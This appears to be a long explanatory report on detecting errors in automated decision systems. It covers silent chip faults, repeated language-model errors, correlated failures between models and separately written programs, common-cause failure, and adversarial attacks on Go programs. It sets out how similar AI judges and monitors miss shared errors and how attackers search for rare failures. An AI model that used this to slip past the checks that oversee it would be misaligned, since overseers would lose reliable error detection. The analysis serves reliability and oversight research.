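Facebook traced missing files to a processor core that calculated 1.1 to the 53rd power, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for the 52nd power. The 0 caused the software to treat the file as empty and skip it, and the machine's logs showed no problem.

Later work confirmed that these defects are common enough to matter at scale. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one silent fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same figure for Google. It reports a range of 318 to 1,857 per million chips across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement over time. The median defective processor gave a wrong result about once in 50 days of testing.

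A contributor to the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, called measuring the rate of silent errors "a contradiction in terms". On one widely used platform, Google's tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, investigation of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into important software found the remaining 10%. The early tests may have caught an even smaller share of all the defective machines, since some may never have been identified.

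Frequent testing finds many faults sooner, but some faults need a different type of test. Meta (2022) compared long tests, which took minutes and ran on each machine about every 180 days during maintenance, with short tests, which took a fraction of a second and ran alongside normal work. In 15 days, the short tests found 70% of the faults, which would have taken the long tests about six months. Another 23% of faults showed up only in the long tests and 7% only in the short ones.

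Tests also need to resemble the real work. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective graphics processors in a system ByteDance used to train language models. Many of these chips failed only on particular training data. The researchers found them by rerunning the exact work that had gone wrong, and dealt with 40 incidents this way.

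Repeating calculations on different cores can also catch errors. A system by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) caught 87% of errors with one core reserved for checking and 96% with four. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the share caught could differ for natural defects.

### Language models that repeat the same error

A popular way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails on self-consistent errors, which are the same in every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one model answering science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88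 on errors that varied between runs and 0.46 on errors that repeated.

The study also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or more. If this pattern continues, the errors that remain in better models will be harder to detect by repetition. The study tested models from 2024, but several studies from 2026 also support this pattern.

Estimates of how often errors repeat vary widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small model gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on one dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of errors, depending on the dataset. This criterion is looser, because answers in different words can have the same meaning. On six of the seven datasets in the second study,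 the probabilities the model gave to its own words still gave some indication of error when all the answers agreed. But 21% to 56% of these unanimous errors, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the median correct answer.

Reasoning seems to make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models, with and without written reasoning, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning made identical errors more common in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, with a median increase of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the share of wrong-answer pairs that were identical rose from 38% to 51%. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning.

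Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A better model could therefore lower both the error rate, p, and the share of errors caught, c. If p fell from 0.1% to 0.05% while c fell from 60% to 20%, the share of uncorrected errors, p(1 − c), would stay at 0.04%. If the errors came from a shared fault, the number of errors before the alarm, k/c, would triple.

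Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that techniques for detecting false answers actually detect inconsistency. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that depend on disagreement. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that greater self-consistency went with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

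These results make it risky to use an average value of c. Suppose rerunning claims catches 60% of all the office's errors. If the software reverses day and month on one company's payslips in every run, rerunning those claims catches none of these errors, and the alarm never sounds. The office needs to estimate c for the faults that could cause a bad year. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with outside evidence as the most direct way to detect confident errors that repeat. The office could, for example, compare the dates with the employer's own records.

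### Choosing how to look for faults

Random audits are probably the best starting point. If the office rechecks 40 randomly chosen claims a day, or 1% of the total, it finds an average of 0.4 of the errors caused by the 1% fault each day. Complaints reveal just as many when c is 1%, but they arrive among ten other complaints a day, whereas the audit would find only 0.04 errors a day in a system working at its usual 0.1% error rate. At a rate of one false alarm every 12 years, auditing cuts the minimum delay before the alarm from 1,013 days to about 12, and the number of errors before the alarm to about 490. If each audit takes half an hour, the office needs about three full-time staff to do them.

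Audits also provide an estimate of p, and the share of errors found in audits that claimants had already reported provides an estimate of c. Both estimates are too favourable if the auditors make the same mistakes as the system, so the auditors should decide each claim without seeing the system's answer and sometimes obtain evidence from outside the file.

Planted test cases are claims with known answers that the office runs through the live system. They take little work because nobody has to work out the right answer again. If 500 planted cases were representative of current claims, a fault affecting 1% of claims would have a 99% chance of affecting at least one of them, but a fault affecting 0.1% would have only a 39% chance. The main weakness is that old cases will not contain a new payslip layout, so the office should keep adding recently audited claims. It can also plant wrong decisions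 among the files its auditors check, to measure how many they catch.

Following up outcomes means comparing decisions with later information, such as a claimant's income in the next year's tax records. This can reveal errors that neither the claimant nor the auditor could see. But it is slow. A 10% fault that continued for a year before the records arrived would cause 100,000 errors. The office should use it to find weak, lasting faults and to check its audits.

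Easier appeals raise c, but they may also bring in more complaints about correct decisions. The number of errors before an alarm is proportional to b/c², so if a simpler form tripled both b and c, the 1% fault would cause about 13,000 errors before the alarm instead of 40,000. Clear letters also raise c, because people cannot appeal against decisions they don't know about, as happened in Michigan. Appeals will still miss most errors in the claimant's favour, so the office has to find those through audits.

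Automatic stopping rules shorten the response time. Software companies often use them in canary tests, which *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and ends the test as soon as the counts show that the new one performs worse. This requires a statistical test designed for repeated checking, because an ordinary test repeated every day will eventually give a false alarm.

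Suppose the office gives a new version only 5% of claims at first. With k = 50 and c = 10%, it still takes 500 errors from a 10% fault to produce enough reports for an alarm. But the errors made while the office waits for those reports and responds to the alarm fall to a twentieth. With a reporting delay of 20 days and a response time of five, the total falls from 10,500 to 1,000. However, the alarm takes 45 working days, so the office could not safely release a new version every month if it relied on complaints.

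Combining the trial with audits solves most of this problem. The new version decides 200 claims a day, and the office could use all 40 of its daily audits to check them. It could then stop the new version automatically whenever auditors find two errors on the same day, which would happen by chance about once in five years at the usual error rate. This rule would have more than a 90% chance of stopping a 10% fault on the first day, after about 20 wrong decisions. A 1% fault would last about 14 days on average and cause about 28 wrong decisions.

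The office has to decide in advance who may override the rule and what happens to pending claims. In Robodebt, staff had already reported the fault and managers let the system keep running, so a lower alarm threshold would not have helped. A rule that stops the system by default would at least have required someone to take responsibility for restarting it.

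## Adding a second check that may share the same errors

Audits and stopping rules catch a fault after it has begun to harm claimants. The office could also run a second system on every claim and have staff review each claim where the results differ before sending a decision. This protects claimants only from errors the second system does not repeat.

### The chance that both systems are wrong

Suppose two systems are each wrong on 1% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of 1% of claims, or 0.01%. This calculation tempts designers because it seems to turn two systems with two nines into one with four. If the errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that both are wrong is

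p² + φp(1 − p).

In this section, φ is the correlation between two systems' errors on the same claim, not between one system's errors on different claims as in earlier sections. With p = 1% and φ = 0.3, the probability that both systems are wrong about a claim is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%. This is about 31 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

| Error correlation (φ) | Both wrong, if each is wrong on 1% of claims | Claims a year that both get wrong, if each is wrong on 0.1% |
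|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 101 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 301 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 600 |

When errors are rare, p² hardly matters, and the second system repeats a fraction of the first system's errors close to φ. At φ = 0.3, the second check leaves slightly under a third of the errors. Cutting both systems' error rates tenfold would barely change that fraction if φ stayed the same.

φ can mislead when the two systems differ in accuracy. The general formula is

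p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the first system is wrong on 0.1% of claims, the second on 1%, and φ is again 0.3, the second system repeats 95% of the first system's errors. The second system makes so many other errors that φ could not rise much above 0.3 even if it repeated all of the first system's errors. A buyer should therefore ask directly what share of the first system's errors the second one repeats.

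The second check adds little review work. If both systems have an error rate of 0.1% and their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.3, they disagree on about 1,400 claims a year, or five or six per working day.

Bad years are harder to judge, because a 30% overlap can arise in two ways. The second system might repeat 30% of the errors from every fault. If the first system then had the fault that makes 400 decisions a day wrong, the other 280 errors a day would appear as disagreements, and the office would know on the first morning that something had broken. Or the second system might repeat all the errors from 30% of faults and none from the rest, so that 30% of faults would cause no disagreement. If a fault occurs once in 100 years, as in system B, the office would then have an unnoticed bad year about once in 333 years, three times as often as its limit allows.

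### The common-cause fraction

Safety engineers describe this second kind of overlap with the common-cause fraction (β), the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. Suppose a plant has two alarms, either of which is enough on its own. Each has undetected failures at a rate λ, and staff test both at intervals of T. On average, one alarm alone would be broken for a fraction λT/2 of the time.

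If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t after the last test is about (λt)², and the average of this over the interval is (λT)²/3. Now let a share β of failures disable both alarms at once. Each alarm then fails alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ, while both fail together at a rate of βλ. The chance that neither works when needed is

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If λT is 0.02, a single alarm is broken 1% of the time. With a second alarm, both are broken 0.013% of the time if β is zero, a 75-fold improvement. If β is 10%, both are broken about 0.11% of the time, only a ninefold improvement, and common causes account for 90% of the remaining risk. Common causes also limit the benefit of more frequent testing. Testing ten times as often would reduce the risk a hundredfold if β were zero, but only about elevenfold if β is 10%.

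In a 61508 Association example with almost the same numbers, two shutdown valves have λT = 0.018 and β = 10%, and the chance that both are stuck when needed is 0.00105. This pair accounts for about four-fifths of the risk that the whole safety system fails, although every part has a backup. The Association notes that designers typically pick the most cautious value of β without evaluating it properly. For sensors that vote two out of three, the standard multiplies β by 1.5, since any two that fail together can outvote the third.

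Nuclear plants provide some of the best measurements. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) analyses failure records from US plants. For components installed in pairs, it estimates that 2% of failure events between 1997 and 2015 disabled both, down from 4% between 1991 and 2005. An event that disables both components is counted once but is a failure of each, so β is roughly double these percentages. The table also shows the gain from adding a second component if λT were 0.02.

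| Equipment | Failure events that disable both | β | Improvement from the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common causes | 0% | 0% | 75 times |
| Motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 1.1% | 2% | 29 times |
| All components, 1997–2015 | 2% | 4% | 19 times |
| Intake screens that clog in extreme conditions | 15% | 27% | 3.7 times |

The estimate for intake screens is based on only eight shared events, but its direction makes sense because the same water reaches both screens. Similarly, an unusual wave of claims can reach two systems in a claims office at once. Across all the equipment, shared design was the most common link between failures, followed by shared maintenance and a shared environment. Common-cause events also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, so operators can change β to some extent.

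For the claims office, β is the share of faults in the first system that the second system also has. If the two systems quickly disagree when only one has a fault, the remaining danger is a fault in both. System B's fault occurs once in 100 years, so the office needs a β of at most 10% to limit unnoticed bad years to one in 1,000. With a β of 4%, the typical figure for nuclear equipment, an unnoticed bad year would occur once in 2,500 years.

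That figure probably does not carry over to software. Two identical pumps seldom wear out on the same day. A program does not wear out, so an identical copy has exactly the same faults. This makes β 100%, so a second program can help only if it differs from the first.

### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong falls quickly as the number of teams grows.

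In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a missile-defence program that uses radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not communicate, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a later analysis, Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

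*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code on their own. It kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the number of random inputs. Twenty-three models, run across five coding tools, each wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

Most of the 48 programs were excellent, and 27 made no errors on any of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Among the Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected.

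The main cause was one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), which lie almost in a line, the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models. OpenAI's Codex was the only tool whose admitted programs never failed.

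Another error came from the specification, which allows two ways of comparing an angle with a limit. They are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different answers under the specification's rounding rule. Programs that used one method disagreed with the reference program, which used the other. A vague regulation could cause the same trouble in a claims office, because two systems may share a reading of it that differs from the court's.

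### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. When a group of three contains at least two of these programs, they outvote the third on those inputs even if it is right. This happens in 5,406 of the groups, or 31%. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, because voting removed nearly every other failure.

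Separating the shared mistake from the rest makes the effect of voting clearer:

| | Average failures, single program | Average failures, group of three |
|---|---|---|
| The shared 419 inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | almost 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting almost eliminated the errors that programs made on their own but reduced the shared ones by only a sixth. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed on about 1% of inputs. This program had roughly a 12% chance of passing the 200-case entry test, and a 1,000-case test would almost certainly have excluded it. Ron and colleagues therefore seem a little generous in calling their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy.

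Adding voters would help slowly here. In about 27% of groups of five, a majority would still share the mistake, while a vote of all 48 programs would get these inputs right because only 18 of them make the mistake. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, adding voters would have made the result worse.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison with nuclear equipment. If an engineer had picked one of the 18 faulty programs and chosen a backup at random from the other 47, the backup would have had the same fault 36% of the time. This is one fault in one small program, so it is weak evidence about β for software in general. But if β were 36%, an office with system B's fault would have an unnoticed bad year about once in 280 years, which is too often to meet its limit.

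*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test. Single programs succeeded 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%.

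The choice of model mattered most. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions made little difference, even when Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions. The least correlated pair of models achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. But even the strongest pair was right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the best model without any voting. An office that can afford two systems should first check whether the better one alone does as well as both together.

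Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. A second system may therefore help less in unusual conditions, even if it was added mainly for them. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of looking at overall totals instead of the layout of the input. The study did not include the largest models, and contest problems are tidier than most office work, though that should make it easier for errors to be independent.

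### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

A claims office would probably ask two language models to judge the claim itself, and several studies have compared models on questions of judgement or fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, the two agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

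The office learns of an error only if the two systems give different answers. If both get the amount of a benefit wrong by different sums, the disagreement still sends the claim to staff, but if both wrongly refuse the claim, the error goes unnoticed. Many decisions in a claims office are yes or no, and two wrong answers to such a decision are always the same.

Buying the second model from a different company seems to help only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on the other. Sharing a basic architecture raised it by about eight points. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for developer and, where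 known, architecture and size.

Shared errors also distort measurements of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. An office that audited a model's work with a similar model would therefore miss errors and underestimate its error rate.

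Some of the errors that models appear to share come from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test. As models improve, flawed questions make up a larger share of the "errors" that remain, which may explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes.

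The trend is also not universal, since Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures in programming than weaker ones. The studies measure different things, because Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. An office can't tell from either result how much two particular models' errors will overlap on its own claims.

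*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed this. Three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of cases. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people's forecasts are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

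The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who both say 50% are therefore wrong by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens, even if they share no bias. Some of the 0.77 must reflect events nobody could have predicted. The human figures also come from other research, not from the same 568 questions.

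### Shared difficulty

The strongest challenge to these findings is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026) tested this in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, using past results covering 395 models and 27,842 questions. Zinner first used the measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which adjusts for each model's accuracy but not for question difficulty. The median agreement between models was 0.498, where zero means no more overlap than chance would produce. Zinner then fitted a standard statistical model from educational testing, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. After this adjustment, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero.

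In a second test, with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained after the adjustment. Which models failed together had little to do with which companies made them, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of the number of independent checks.

The first result calls for caution, partly because only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. The adjustment also infers a question's difficulty from how the models performed on it. If nearly all models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard, even if a person would find them easy. The method can show that particular pairs of models have little extra in common, but it cannot rule out a weakness that almost all of them share.

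Even if Zinner is right that difficulty explains most of the overlap, a second check can still miss far more errors than the average error rates suggest. Suppose 0.2% of claims are hard, and each system has a separate 50% chance of getting a hard claim wrong but never errs on the rest. Each has an average error rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent once difficulty is known. But both are wrong on a quarter of the hard claims, which is 500 claims a year, while multiplying the two average error rates predicts only one.

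Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described the general result in 1985, in response to the hopes for N-version programming. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. No amount of separation between the programmers removes it, as long as both programs come from the same pool of possible programs.

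Hard claims need not cause a bad year if their share is steady. In the example, 500 joint errors a year is well within the limit of 2,000. But if a change in the law made 2% of claims hard instead of 0.2%, both systems would be wrong on 5,000 claims a year. The mix of claims then acts like the common factor in the one-factor model, except that it affects both systems. Disagreements would also rise, from four a day to 40, and the office would notice this within a day or two.

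The distinction between difficulty and a shared defect matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Replacing one of the models may help if both have inherited the same defect, but if the claims are hard for every model, the office needs to identify those claims and decide them another way.

Zinner also found that giving models severely conflicting instructions made them fail together about 4.3 times as often. The test was deliberately harsh and does not show how often such conflicts arise in practice, but an office could create one by giving both systems a manual that contradicts itself.

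### Making joint errors less common

The second system could use different evidence. If an employer's payslip is wrong or forged, two models that rely on it will probably both be wrong, even if different developers built them, but tax records might reveal the problem. HMRC's payroll check was a second source, but it cleared fewer than half of the wrongly suspended families. Many of the others may not have had a job on the payroll, so an office may need more than one alternative source.

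Zinner's results make this advice less certain. Zinner predicted that changing the source of evidence would reduce joint failure more than replacing one model with another, but two experiments contradicted the prediction. Replacing the model also changed the service it ran through, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the supplier. When Zinner deliberately gave several models the same wrong evidence, the results were too imprecise to show how much this increased joint failure. An office would probably benefit most from listing the records that each type of decision depends on and finding a second source for those that could be wrong on a large scale.

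Simple fixed rules can also help because they do not share a language model's error patterns. If the software reverses day and month on a payslip, 5 November becomes 11 May, and a rule that flags pay dates outside the claim period would catch the error. The rule costs almost nothing to run and treats every claim the same way. It would not catch 3 April being misread as 4 March if both dates fell within the period. Fixed rules can also be wrong on a very large scale, as Robodebt's averaging was, so the office should let them stop a decision but not make one.

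People may be the most independent check, but they are expensive and only partly independent. Spending half an hour on each of 4,000 claims a day would require about 270 full-time staff. Reviewing only the claims on which the two systems disagree would take a few hours a day, but staff would never see the claims that both systems get wrong. The office should therefore use its 40 daily audits on claims where the systems agree. People and models may also share biases. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be wrong on the same subjects as the models, and takes this as a sign that models learned human biases from their training data. The comparison covered only five subjects, so it is suggestive at best.

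People also need evidence that would let them disagree with the system, which HMRC's staff lacked without the payroll check.

Developers could also train two models specifically to avoid joint errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies mathematically how to produce several accurate models from one set of training data so that they are rarely all wrong on the same case. How to do this depends on why a model gets a case wrong.

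Some errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. Training again on the same data with new random choices can then produce a model that gets the case right. The paper proves that this works if the training method is stable, meaning that with its random choices fixed it usually gives the same answer on a case whichever sample of data it learned from. If q is the chance that one model is wrong on a case and ρ is the chance that the answer changes with the sample, then for most samples the chance that k models are all wrong is at most

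(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 5%, ρ = 0.01% and three models, this is about 0.13%. The guarantee requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows at least roughly with 1/ρ².

Other errors come from the sample of data itself, such as when it contains nobody from a small group. New random choices do little to reduce these errors. The developer can instead train each model on a separate part of the data. If each model is wrong on a case with probability q, two models trained on independent samples are both wrong with probability q². Each model has less data and may be less accurate, but the paper shows that two models trained on separate halves can have a lower joint error rate than the best general guarantee for one model trained on all the data. It recommends this simpler method unless stability is needed for another reason.

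These proofs concern yes-or-no classification and assume that the answers in the training data are correct. The result for separate halves also assumes that some available rule gets every case right. An office would probably train on its own past decisions, and if its staff had always misread one regulation, classifiers trained on separate halves of the data would learn the same mistake.

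## Allowing for people who search for the rare failure

The calculations so far assume that people don't choose their claims to exploit the system's weaknesses. Most don't, but anyone who gains from an error has a reason to look for a claim that causes one and then submit it repeatedly. The average error rate on ordinary claims is a poor guide to how often this will succeed.

### The error rate when people know a failure

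Let a be the share of cases that come from people using a known failure, and s the share of those attempts that succeed. All other cases go wrong at the ordinary average error rate, p. The overall error rate is then

(1 − a)p + as.

In an office that handles 1,000,000 claims a year, a failure that affects one ordinary input in ten million causes one error a decade, and the office will probably never notice it. If 1% of claimants learn to trigger the failure and succeed 90% of the time, it causes 9,000 errors a year, or 90,000 times as many.

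Better accuracy on ordinary claims would barely help. With p at 0.1%, the office would make about 9,990 errors a year, and a system that made no ordinary errors would still make 9,000. If ordinary errors are independent and reach 1,100 in a bad year, the limit of 2,000 leaves room for 900 more. About 1,000 people, or one claimant in 1,000, could use the failure before the office exceeded its limit.

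The limit of 2,000 also suits these errors poorly, because it is based on the appeals team's capacity and nobody appeals against a payment they obtained on purpose. The office therefore needs a separate limit for errors that people exploit deliberately, probably set as an amount of money.

### What it costs to find and use a failure

A rare failure can do this much damage only if someone finds it, confirms that it works, shares it or files under many names, and reuses it before the office corrects the system.

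How long the search takes depends mostly on how quickly someone can make attempts. Someone trying inputs at random would need ten million attempts on average to find the failure in the example. A person who can file only one claim a year has almost no chance of finding it. But if the office offered an online eligibility checker that ran the same model and accepted 100 trial claims a second, the search would take about 28 hours. Immediate feedback makes the search even faster, because the searcher can keep adjusting the inputs that come closest to failing.

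People searching for a failure can easily confirm that they have found one if success is obvious. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, makes this point about attacks on codes. Anyone can check an attack that recovers secret keys in a few hours by running it, but a subtle speed-up may need experts to check it. Claims fraud is easy to confirm because the fraudster can see whether the money arrives.

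Sharing costs almost nothing online, though it also makes it more likely that the office will hear about the trick. Reuse is cheap if every claim goes to an identical copy of the same model, and it remains possible for as long as the office is slow to correct the fault. Putting these together, a search is worth its cost if

uses before correction × s × gain per success > cost per attempt / chance that an attempt finds the failure.

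If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, finding a one-in-ten-million failure costs $10,000 on average. With a gain of $1,000 per success and s = 90%, the search pays for itself after 12 uses. If an attempt costs $1, the search costs $10 million on average and takes more than 11,000 uses to pay for itself.

A trick is harder to reuse against a human workforce than against a single model. Suppose a trick works 90% of the time on 10 of the office's 100 clerks and never on the others. If 10,000 people try it on clerks assigned at random, 900 succeed and 9,100 fail, and each failure might alert a clerk. Against a single model with the same weakness, 9,000 succeed and 1,000 fail. The difference is smaller for tricks that exploit what clerks have in common. Most clerks who follow the same manual will accept a forged letter that meets its requirements, and fraudsters have long shared forgeries and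 telephone scripts that work.

### Superhuman Go programs

The best experimental evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacking programs played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could consult its neural network as often as they needed. They therefore got immediate feedback and faced no penalty for failed attempts.

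The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attack lost all 1,000 games it played.

So they trained a second attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and fails to see that its opponent can capture the whole ring. Training this attack took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and over 100 times as much as the first attack, but it also worked against much stronger settings. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer,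 KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so low confidence would not have served as a warning.

The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. A deliberate search found failures that years of ordinary use had not revealed.

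The ring attack also worked on other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures understate how much the programs shared the weakness, because the attacking program still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, and beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

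### Attempts to defend the programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further and won 47% of 400 games against that version when it used 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions, along with two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

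| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
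| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, but it rarely won once the program searched more deeply.

For a claims office, the most useful finding may be that blocking one known attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring attack, and a human player would find them about equally easy to handle. An office that corrects a failure should therefore assume that close variants still work until it has searched for them. The transformer had the same weakness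 despite its different design, so a second check may share the first one's weakness even if it is designed differently.

A human has since beaten KataGo without such a trick. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match in July 2026 and won the next two. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper describes Shin's win in the second game as careful play to protect that lead, so the match doesn't show whether current versions still have the ring weakness. Shin won with a two-stone advantage, whereas an expert who knew the weakness had won after giving KataGo nine stones. The versions and settings differed, but the large gap between those handicaps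 shows how much knowing about a failure can help.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

An office can learn something about rare failures before they happen. A language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that an input causes bad behaviour instead of recording whether it did so once. A test in which nothing goes wrong can then still show that some inputs are more likely to cause failure than others.

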